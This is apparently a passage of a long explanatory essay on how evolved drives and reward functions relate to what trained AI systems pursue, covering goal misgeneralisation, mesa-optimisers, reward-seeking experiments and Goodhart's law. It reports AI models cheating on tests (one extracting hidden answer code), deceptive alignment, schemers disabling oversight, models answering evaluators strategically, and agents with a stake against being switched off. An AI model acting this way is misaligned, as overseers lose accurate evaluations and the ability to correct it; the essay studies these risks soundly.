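The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in the first half could affect its fitness until the second half. Out of more than 54,000 candidates, the best reward function made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing other things while hungry. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they immediately ate at nearly their full rate, while agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn how to get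 food from the boxes.

Evidence from animals suggests that evolution built in a drive to explore. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation derives from bodily needs, so an animal comes to like exploring only because exploring has led to food or relief. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, collect evidence against this view. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and some will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it leads to food or relief. Animals also lose interest in a learned reward when it stops predicting food, but they stay interested in exploring. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between curiosity and hunger. Both are built in, and they differ in how directly the behaviour they reward leads to offspring.

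The box and water experiments tested every candidate reward on a list, so they show which drives would be best but not that evolution would find them. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let a population evolve in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their simulated creatures lived among plants, predators, trees and walls, and each inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, computed a number for how good the creature's situation was from what it sensed. Nobody specified which situations should score well. The action network selected the creature's actions and changed with experience, so that an action became more likely to be repeated if the evaluation rose after it. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations.

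Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest, followed fairly closely by those that could only learn. Those that could only evolve did much worse. Ackley and Littman attributed this to a good evaluation being easier to find than good behaviour. A few connections can make being near plants pleasant, but knowing which way to move in every situation takes many more. This is a good argument for drives in general, although it comes from one simulated world with simple creatures.

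### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

A perfect learner in the food and water world would not need thirst, because it would work out that drinking makes later meals possible and seek water as a sub-goal. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested whether extra rewards make up for a learner's limits. The agent was a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each time it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer cared only about how many worms the bird ate.

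They first limited how many steps ahead the bird could plan. Finding a worm could take a plan of up to eight steps. A bird that planned only three steps ahead often saw no reward in any direction, so it wandered at random. They therefore added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action immediately gives a reward of 0, and returning to it after ten steps gives 0.9, so the bird explores more systematically. At some planning depths, the extra reward helped at least as much as two more steps of planning. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all or to one that could plan eight steps ahead.

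In another experiment the bird could plan as far as it liked, but it couldn't see a worm until it stood on it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. These are the results, converted from worms per step:

| Agent | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | about 116,000 |
| Moves at random | about 167 |
| Rewarded for worms and for actions not taken recently | about 13 |
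| Remembers where it has looked and plans fully | about 9 |

The bird that received exactly the designer's objective did far worse than random movement, probably because it planned with a model that couldn't represent where the worm might be. The best reward for this bird put a weight of 0.989 on actions the bird hadn't taken recently and only 0.147 on worms.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from such additions. If so, many drives exist because animals plan poorly, and a better planner would need fewer of them. A designer would also have to revise the drives as the machine improved. A bird that could maximise those two weights perfectly might well prefer wandering to eating, although nobody wanted wandering for its own sake. This would be an example of the process Nick Land described, in which a means becomes an end.

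### Building drives into machines

The best-known design with built-in drives is in Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposes a machine with a two-part cost module. The designers write the first part, the intrinsic cost, which calculates the machine's current discomfort, for example from a low battery. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. The machine chooses actions by simulating them in its world model and picking those with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be fixed so that learning cannot change what counts as discomfort.

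He suggests that designers could motivate a legged robot to learn to walk by making it comfortable when it stands up. They could also make a machine comfortable when it sees joy in people nearby. A voltmeter can measure a battery's charge, but joy requires a detector, and the machine would then pursue whatever the detector registers as joy. Heylighen retells Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a machine that judges happiness by smiling faces and fills the universe with tiny smileys. Making the cost unchangeable prevents the machine from rewriting it but doesn't remove loopholes that were there from the start.

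Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the human brain in a similar way. What he calls the learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He estimates that it takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and learns nearly everything it knows during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely built by the genes and supplies the innate reactions and rewards. (How much of the larger part is truly learned from scratch is a matter of debate among neuroscientists.)

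Byrnes draws a warning from this description of the brain. Neuroscientists who think about algorithms mostly study the learning part. If they succeed, engineers could copy that part and give it any drives they liked, just as the chess program AlphaZero would have learned to lose very well if its designers had reversed the reward. The copy would have no inclination towards friendship or fairness unless someone installed drives that lead to them, and nobody yet knows which drives would.

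A designer can also let a process like evolution tune the drives. Branwen describes how DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. After sets of matches, the trainers replaced weak agents with mutated copies of stronger ones, and the mutations changed the internal rewards. Agents rewarded only for winning would have learned very slowly, and agents rewarded only for points could have learned to chase points at the expense of winning, as a chess program can learn to capture pieces at the expense of the game. Selecting agents by their match results tended to remove internal rewards that encouraged useless behaviour. This worked because the trainers could count wins and run huge numbers of matches, which they could not do for a goal such as running a hospital well.

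### How genes could specify a social desire

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discusses how evolution could have made people care about their social standing. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, because genes can wire the nose's chemical sensors to the neurons that signal reward. But no sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to infer it from faces, tone of voice and memories of who said what. Sutskever is confident that the desire for standing is innate, and he thinks it evolved recently and quickly, but he doesn't know how genes could tie a desire to the result of such a complicated calculation.

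Sutskever rejects his own guess that the genes specify a location in the brain and attach reward to activity there. The guess rests on the fact that most brain regions sit in about the same place in everyone. Patel objects that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual area, yet he would be surprised if they stopped wanting to be liked. Sutskever gives the stronger counterexample of children who lose half of their brain to surgery and end up with all the usual regions in the remaining half. A reward tied to a location in the missing half should have disappeared with it.

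Byrnes raises the same difficulty in *Reward Is Not Enough*, using a young songbird that must practise for a long time before it sings well. A reward for getting better would not keep a slow learner practising. Evolution would favour a bird that aims to sing well, but most birds probably can't form that thought, and even if they could, the genes would still need some way to find it among everything else the bird had learned. He concludes that the bird must rely on a cruder reward.

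Elsewhere Byrnes suggests how crude signals might become attached to sophisticated ideas. The steering part of the brain has simple detectors, such as one that triggers fear when something small scuttles. The learning part gradually learns to predict these reactions from its much richer concepts. Eventually the mere thought of a spider in the next room is frightening, even though the genes never had to specify the concept "spider". Wanting to be admired might develop in a similar way from innate reactions to smiles, touch and angry voices, but he regards the social case as unsolved.

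The puzzle may be a little easier than Sutskever suggests, because part of the mechanism could be old. Many animals that live in groups have dominance hierarchies, as Heylighen points out, so our ancestors probably cared about rank long before they were human. This would explain why a few recent changes were enough, but not how the first social animals came to care about rank.

Patel wonders whether old drives count as an alignment success, since they still guide people in a world so unlike the one where they evolved. He says the brainstem in effect supplies the drive for a successful mate, and the cortex works out what success means today. If engineers understood how the brain does this, they might be able to give a machine a drive whose meaning grows with the machine's understanding. At present they can reliably build only drives tied to a sensor.

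### An infant without drives

If people want wealth and power because of their drives, a mind without drives should want neither. If an infant felt no hunger, pain, cold, curiosity or need for company, but could otherwise learn as well as any other, it would have no reason to reach for milk, or later to earn money or run for office. By this argument, machines would also have no reason to seek power unless someone gave them human drives.

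For a reward learner the first step is correct. If the reward is 0 at every step, the return is 0 whatever the learner does. All policies are tied, and nothing favours getting rich over lying still. Sutskever mentions a case that points the same way. He had read about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. (This is only one case, retold from memory, and the man had grown up with normal emotions.)

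The first step doesn't fully support the second. Heylighen holds that a desire for domination is typical of systems whose ancestors competed for resources, and that AI systems have no such history. Users select them for being useful, which makes them more likely to flatter people than to want to rule them. But a system with no drive for power can still have a reason to seek it. In the food and water world, a good enough learner would walk to the water even without a thirst penalty, because it can't eat otherwise. Money and influence are similarly useful for a great many goals. The infant has no use for them because it has no goals at all, but a machine that does useful work has at least the goals its users give it.

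Heylighen also rejects the general claim that most goals lead to the same sub-goals. He argues that the real world has so many possible outcomes that no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function. This is a good objection if the machine has to evaluate every possible outcome, but a weaker one if it uses rough estimates, as people do when they save money without knowing what they will spend it on.

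A mind could also seek wealth without an evolved drive to do so. An infant that learned only to predict what people do next would learn that people try to get rich, and if it then acted on its predictions, it might do the same. Heylighen himself says that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. The infant argument therefore rules out seeking wealth or power only in a mind that has no goals at all, not even ones picked up by imitation.

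### Is fitness an objective?

The comparison with evolution has so far treated fitness as an objective function. Fitness was one in the gridworlds, where Singh and colleagues wrote down F and a computer searched for the highest score. Nobody writes down such a function in nature, though biologists can count the offspring after animals reproduce.

The difference matters because fitness depends on competitors. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height. Once every tree is tall, none gets more light than before, and all of them need more energy to maintain their trunks. Selection favoured the fitter tree at every step, but no fixed score went up, and the trees as a whole are worse off. Fitness behaves like an objective function only while the surroundings, including rivals, stay roughly the same, so the "optimal" reward function is an idealisation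 of what evolution produces.

Improvement requires more than a score. Branwen notes that evolution also needs things that copy themselves, vary and undergo selection. Companies vary, and the bad ones go bankrupt, but a successful company cannot copy itself, because a new division may share nothing that made the parent successful. He thinks this is why the average company is hardly more efficient than one from 50 years ago, apart from what new technology has added. Neural networks can be copied perfectly, so selection can work much better on them than on companies.

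It is also doubtful that an individual's drives add up to a single objective. Heylighen says that hunger, fear and attachment act on different parts of the problem and over different spans of time, and that nothing combines them into one number. In the gridworlds, the researchers chose to combine hunger and thirst into a single number. A real animal that is both hungry and frightened has to do something, and its choice reveals some trade-off. But a single reward can represent these trade-offs only if they are consistent, as Bowling and colleagues showed for preferences in general.

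### Does training resemble evolution or a lifetime?

People who use evolution to predict how AI systems will behave usually compare training a neural network to natural selection, but one could also compare it to childhood. Patel asked Sutskever about both comparisons for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Sutskever said that pre-training is meant to fill both roles but differs from each. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but understands what they know more deeply. He thought evolution might have an advantage over pre-training because it gave people emotions that help them make decisions, and it isn't obvious that a model could get those from text.

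Training works more like learning than like evolution. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the loss, whereas evolution tries out whole organisms and keeps those that reproduce. Heylighen plays down this difference, describing reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error that drives evolution. That is fair as a broad description, but efficiency affects what each process can store. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genes cannot list the connections, so they have to produce a learner with drives. Gradient descent sets every connection of a network directly, so it can instill knowledge and habits without relying on drives.

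Meta-learning systems such as RL² nevertheless have two levels, as evolution does. The outer algorithm resembles evolution, although it uses gradients, and learning within a task resembles an animal's learning during its lifetime. How well the comparison with evolution fits therefore depends on the system.

If training is like evolution, the training objective corresponds to fitness, and the trained system may have drives of its own that went along with a good score during training but no longer do. If training is like a lifetime, the objective corresponds to the drives themselves, such as hunger, and the system would seek a good score as a person seeks food. Under either comparison, one still has to examine a particular system to find out what it has learned.

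### Whether evolution selected for intelligence

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions whether intelligence is such a successful product of evolution, which is sometimes cited as proof that a simple objective leads to general intelligence. Cyanobacteria have existed for about 3 billion years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. The asteroid impact that wiped out most dinosaurs killed around 76% of all species. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food and live in burrows or water, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Mammal brains grew afterwards, when many ecological niches had become vacant.

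Klotz also reports evidence on the other side. Bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, and natural selection is unlikely to have kept an organ that uses so much energy unless it helped humans survive or reproduce. But in mammals, a large brain is associated with a higher risk of extinction, because big-brained species have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

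These findings are compatible because selection within a population favours a trait that helps individuals leave more offspring, even if it makes the species more likely to die out. Klotz's strongest evidence concerns how long lineages last, so it shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee survival, but not that selection failed to favour intelligence in our ancestors. He also compares how long horseshoe crabs, a group of species, have existed with how long *Homo sapiens*, a single species, has. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with mammals, which also survived the asteroid.

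Klotz adds that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the species that has it, such as nuclear weapons. That may be true, but humans are the only example to judge from, and they haven't gone extinct.

Selection favoured intelligence where it helped animals to reproduce, and in most lineages it apparently didn't help enough to outweigh its disadvantages. Klotz cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that complex nervous systems are a net benefit only in certain conditions, which Klotz describes as rapid change, social competition and unpredictable supplies of food. Similarly, how much a machine with built-in drives would have to learn depends on its surroundings as well as on the drives. If thirst did not stop the agent in the food and water world from eating, its best policy would be to find the food, stand next to it and eat for the rest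 of its life.

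## From the training objective to what the trained system pursues

Training, whether it is more like evolution or childhood, changes a system in the same three steps. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns the action a score, and training makes that behaviour more or less likely. What the system ends up pursuing depends on what these steps can teach it.

### How a score changes behaviour

Suppose the cleaning robot finds a piece of litter, and its network gives equal probability to putting it in the bin and pushing it under the rug. The robot picks one at random, and the training program records the choice and the return that followed. Under policy gradient, the method that Karpathy's Pong program used, the training program then changes each adjustable number θ in the network by

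Δθ = η × G × d(log p)/dθ

Here p is the probability the network gave the chosen action, G is the return and η is the step size. The last factor is the rate at which the logarithm of p rises with θ. If a single θ controls the choice, and the probability of using the bin is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), then θ = 0 gives a probability of 50%. With a step size of 1, using the bin once for a return of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A second success raises the probability to 71%. If the first return had been −1, the probability would have dropped to 38%.

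The return in this formula is only a multiplier that sets how much the update strengthens or weakens what the robot just did. The network doesn't need to receive the return as an input, so a robot can learn from rewards without representing reward.

Reinforcement learning for language models works in a similar way. The model writes several solutions to a programming task, an automated grader scores them by running tests, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of solution that passed.

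Once training stops, the scores no longer affect the agent's behaviour. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent from the target states that the agent steers towards. People keep learning while they act, so the metric continues to shape them as they pursue their targets, whereas an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions. If the designers freeze the robot's network in March and abolish the reward in April, the robot will go on doing what it had learned by March.

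### Several goals can earn the same score

A robot that reliably puts litter in the bin might be pursuing a clean floor, a full bin or the score itself. As long as these goals lead to the same actions, they produce the same returns and the same updates, so the scores do not push training toward any one of them.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Nobody can tell from its training whether it will head for a blue door or for a red object that isn't a door. In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp, not the button. But an agent that maximises light and one that maximises button presses both press the button as often as they can, so training,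 which selects on behaviour, doesn't favour one over the other.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but seemed to be using it for a different goal.

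Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it by comparing the hypothesis that a system is an agent optimising some reward function with the hypothesis that it is a device following a fixed rule. A system's goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour is more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. A robot that drives into the same wall all day also earns little reward, but a fixed rule explains its behaviour better.

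The agent missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method by which an agent learned to go for the coin without further rewards, though it kept learning in levels where the coin had moved.

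Varied training only helps if it separates the intended goal from others that would earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether the designers cared about colour or shape. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue the sub-goal of collecting keys even when extra keys were useless.

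These were small networks trained only on their games, so the results show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but not how often in larger systems. The results also raise doubt about whether such an agent has a single goal. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted the return had learned to predict high returns at a location.

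### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about what they call optimisers, systems that search through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimiser, but a bottle cap isn't, because its designer did the search for a shape that keeps water in the bottle. If training produces a network that runs such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

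Training then involves two searches, one inside the other:

θ* = the θ whose policy π(θ) scores highest on the training objective

π(θ) = the policy that scores highest on the mesa-objective inside θ

The outer search scores only the policy, not the mesa-objective, so it can select any mesa-objective whose best policy scores highly in training.

Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots as examples. One robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, so it cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner and eventually discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A third tries to minimise the amount of stuff that exists, and cleans because it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. It would stop cleaning if it learned that this was false. The most worrying case, which they call deceptive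 alignment, is a system that understands the training objective and satisfies it only to protect some other goal.

They expect simple stand-ins for the training objective to be common because these save computation, as thirst did for the agent in the food and water world. They also argue that when many objectives perform equally well in the training environment, training will mostly produce wrong ones, because only one of them is right.

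The number of objectives that fit the training data is, on its own, weak evidence that a system will learn the wrong one. Countless rules also fit an image classifier's training pictures, and most would fail on new pictures, yet trained classifiers often do well on new ones. Training favours some of the solutions that fit, often simple ones, and the right objective may or may not be among them. In CoinRun, "go right" was apparently easier to learn than "get the coin".

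A trained network may not contain an objective at all. It could be a large collection of habits, in which case there is no mesa-objective to go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many systems are like this and say that what produces mesa-optimisers is very poorly understood. Their framework therefore describes how a mesa-optimiser could go wrong, but gives little idea of how likely such failures are.

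Their terms also suggest that designers could build a safe system by writing an objective that captures what they want, training the system on it, and making sure the system cares only about that objective. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a summary by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, reports the AI safety researcher Alex Turner's objection that every step of this plan contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Parents, for example, can raise an honest child without giving the child a formula for honesty to maximise. But if a system ends up maximising something, its designers still need to know what that is.

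### Reward as a cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that systems trained on reward will not, in general, care mainly about reward. When you eat pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to it. These might include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby and the habit of taking out your wallet, but few of them are about reward. Similarly, a robot that earns a reward for putting away litter has mostly been processing images of litter, so training strengthens its ability to recognise litter and its tendency to pick it up. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because that name makes it less tempting to assume that a machine must want it.

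The usual argument on the other side is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. (Evolution selected for fitness, and few animals seek fitness.)

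Theorems also show that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that these theorems assume conditions that real learners don't meet, such as trying every action. An agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would eventually take it, even if it were on the other side of the world.

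Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He limits the argument to policy-gradient methods without a world model, and he agrees that AIXI would maximise reward, because it is defined to do so. He also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desire for reward.

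Language models present a stronger challenge to Turner's account, which works best if a system has no thoughts about reward while its main habits form. A language model has read about reinforcement learning and graders before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may reason about what the tests probably check, and if the resulting solution passes, training strengthens that reasoning too. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case. He also noted that training on a broad range of tasks could favour thoughts about reward, because working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in mazes, sonnets and code, while skill at mazes is reinforced only in mazes. He replied that broad training strengthens the rewarded activities just as much, so his argument doesn't settle which habit will dominate.

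### Predicting motives from what training selects

The online post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* allows that training may select for more than one motive. It describes three kinds of thought patterns that training would keep because of their effects during training. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something close to it, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term goal and cooperate with training to gain influence later. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as flattering the user and writing the expected test results directly into the code.

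If cheating on a test earns the highest score, all three will cheat. After training, a capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to get high scores, and a schemer might try to disable its oversight. A kludge would probably keep flattering users and faking test results, but it is unlikely to pursue an ambitious new plan competently.

The model therefore yields three candidates. All three do equally well in training, so predicting which one training will produce requires a further assumption, such as which pattern is simplest or forms first. The post also says that the model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives, which might matter most. Many human motives come from culture, and AI systems that share memories and communicate could similarly develop new motives after training.

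The AI company Anthropic has another account, called the persona selection model. In this account, a language model is like an author who can simulate many different characters, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. If that is right, rewarding a model for cheating on tests might make it play a character who cheats, and that character might behave badly in other ways too. Predicting the effects of a reward would then require knowing how the training text describes people who behave in the rewarded way.

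### Evidence from language models

A model that does what its developers want and one that does what it expects the grader to reward behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), working with the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. They used training rather than putting these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test.

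In a coding task, both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and completing the task. The researchers used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during reinforcement learning, without safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
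| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The coding tests used similar documents about trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average over 14 tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points.

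This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected behaviour, since the two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. It doesn't show what the public version of o3 would do after safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

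The results fit poorly with Turner's expectation that reward will be a minor motive, but they don't meet his definition of a reward optimizer, because the models that broke their promise did complete the task. A closer example is a transcript in which a user asked for an odd number, the prompt contained a note showing that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often models behave this way.

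Cheating in tests also affects estimates of what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

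| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. They differ by a factor of more than 20 although the model's behaviour was the same in each case, because the result depends on whether the score should count what the model did or what the task was meant to test. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

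In August 2026, METR (2026) also reported that agents in another evaluation seemed mainly interested in how its scorer worked.

Cheating of this kind is reward hacking, but we can't infer the model's motive from it. A model that fakes a test result may want the score, have a habit of making tests pass, or be playing a character who cuts corners. Even if it writes that it wants "more reward", it could just mean that it wants to do well, or be repeating what it has read about AI systems.

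The motive matters because it affects how far the behaviour spreads. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which training models on overt reward hacking made them misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Their explanation is that the models came to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. The persona account would explain the result equally well as a change of character. The effect was smaller when training prompts narrowed the gap between what the developers intended and what the grader rewarded. This suggests that a model can learn different things from the same rewarded action, depending on what it was told about the action.

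### Goodhart's law

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training almost never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, whatever its motives. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The cleaning robot has an approximation error if its network is too small to represent the best policy. It has an estimation error because the offices it trained in are only a sample of the offices it will work in. CoinRun is an example, since its training levels never had a coin in the middle. The robot also has an optimisation error because training stops before finding the best settings for the network. None of the three errors can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if all three are.

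This argument is convincing, but it doesn't account for the size of the errors. A chess program that makes a mistake every hundred games falls short of its objective, but it would still be strange to deny that it plays to win. The shortfall also measures performance, not the learned goal. Two robots can miss the same amount of litter, one because it sees badly and the other because it is trying to fill the bin.

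The objective is usually also an imperfect substitute for what people want. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier and colleagues mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. To describe such cases mathematically, they write the measured score M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

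M = G + ξ

Suppose designers train many cleaning robots and keep the one with the highest score. True cleaning quality ranges from 0 to 10, and a robot's score usually differs from it by less than 1. But one robot in 10,000 has learned to tear up litter, which earns it 1,000 extra points. If the designers choose from 10 robots, there is about a 0.1% chance that the group includes one that tears up litter, so they will almost certainly get a good cleaner. If they choose from 100,000, they will almost certainly get one that tears up litter.

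Selecting harder for the score keeps improving the robots if extreme values are more common in G than in ξ. If they are more common in ξ, the improvement eventually stops, and harder selection can even make the robots worse if the cheats do harm, such as leaving shreds of paper all over the floor.

Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are so complicated that any formula leaves many things out, and nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm. They therefore call for a limit on optimisation, for instance by stopping training early or restricting model size. But uncertainty about how common extreme errors are is not evidence that they are common, and the theorems Maier and colleagues rely on cover only particular families of distributions. Designers can also correct a score when they notice a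 loophole. The argument is strongest where nobody can check the true goal independently, because designers might then mistake a robot that exploits the score for their best one.

### From "trained on X" to "wants X"

If we know only that a system was trained on X, we can reasonably expect it to do what raised X in training, including using any loopholes it found, when it is in similar situations. If we say that the system wants X, we also predict that it should look for new ways to get X when the old ones stop working, and choose X over the things that used to come with it. The CoinRun agent was trained on coins, but when researchers moved the coin, it did not choose the coin over the place where it used to be.

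Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but a particular training run may still produce it. A model trained on sales might pursue money, satisfied customers or a good score from whoever checks the accounts, or it might just have learned what successful salespeople say.

Finding out which of these goals a system pursues requires situations in which the goals lead to different actions and which the system doesn't treat as a test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised when a question was checking for reward-seeking and gave the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid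 detection.

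## Pain avoidance as the objective

Even a system that pursued exactly its training objective would only be as good as that objective. Pain avoidance is an obvious candidate, because Sutton named it, together with gaining pleasure, as what animals aim at. As a formula, it asks a learner to minimise the expected value of

d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …

where dₜ is a damage signal at time t. The signal is 0 when nothing is wrong and rises with the harm. If designers set the reward to −dₜ, any reinforcement learning method can pursue this objective, and the best possible return is 0.

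The formula does not specify what d measures. For the cleaning robot, it could be the reading from a pressure sensor in its bumper, the dents in its casing, or the suffering of everyone in the office. The robot can minimise the reading by unplugging the sensor. To minimise dents it has to avoid collisions, and to minimise suffering it might have to drive between a person and a falling shelf.

The robot need not feel anything in any of these cases. Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, sees no reason to believe that a system would find losing points painful. Brian Tomasik, in a passage that Branwen quotes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a reason to doubt that the minus sign matters. Suppose an agent lives for exactly 1,000 steps and each reward is 0 or slightly negative. Adding 10 to every reward makes them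 all positive, but it adds 10,000 to every plan's total, so the agent behaves as before. It would be strange if this change had turned suffering into happiness. Tomasik finds it more plausible that the difference depends on whether the agent is avoiding or seeking something, though he admits that this is often unclear too. An agent that balances a pole might be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

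### Why switching off can be the best policy

The constant matters once the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose the cleaning robot has a one in ten chance of a painful knock at each step, each knock gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.99. Its average reward is −0.1 per step, and the discounts 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … add up to 100, so working indefinitely is worth −10. If the robot can end the episode by switching itself off, it gets no further penalties, so switching off is worth 0. A robot whose only objective is to avoid pain should therefore switch itself off.

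The designers could add a reward of 0.2 for each step the robot stays on. Working then earns 0.2 − 0.1 per step on average, or +10 in total, which beats switching off. But hiding in a cupboard where nothing bumps into it earns the full 0.2 per step, or +20. Rewarding each step of cleaning instead, with 0.3 for example, makes working better than both switching off and hiding.

| Added reward | Work | Hide in the cupboard | Switch off |
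|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 for each step switched on | +10 | +20 | 0 |
| 0.3 for each step of cleaning | +20 | 0 | 0 |

Either addition also gives the robot something to lose if somebody else switches it off. Without them, it has no reason to object.

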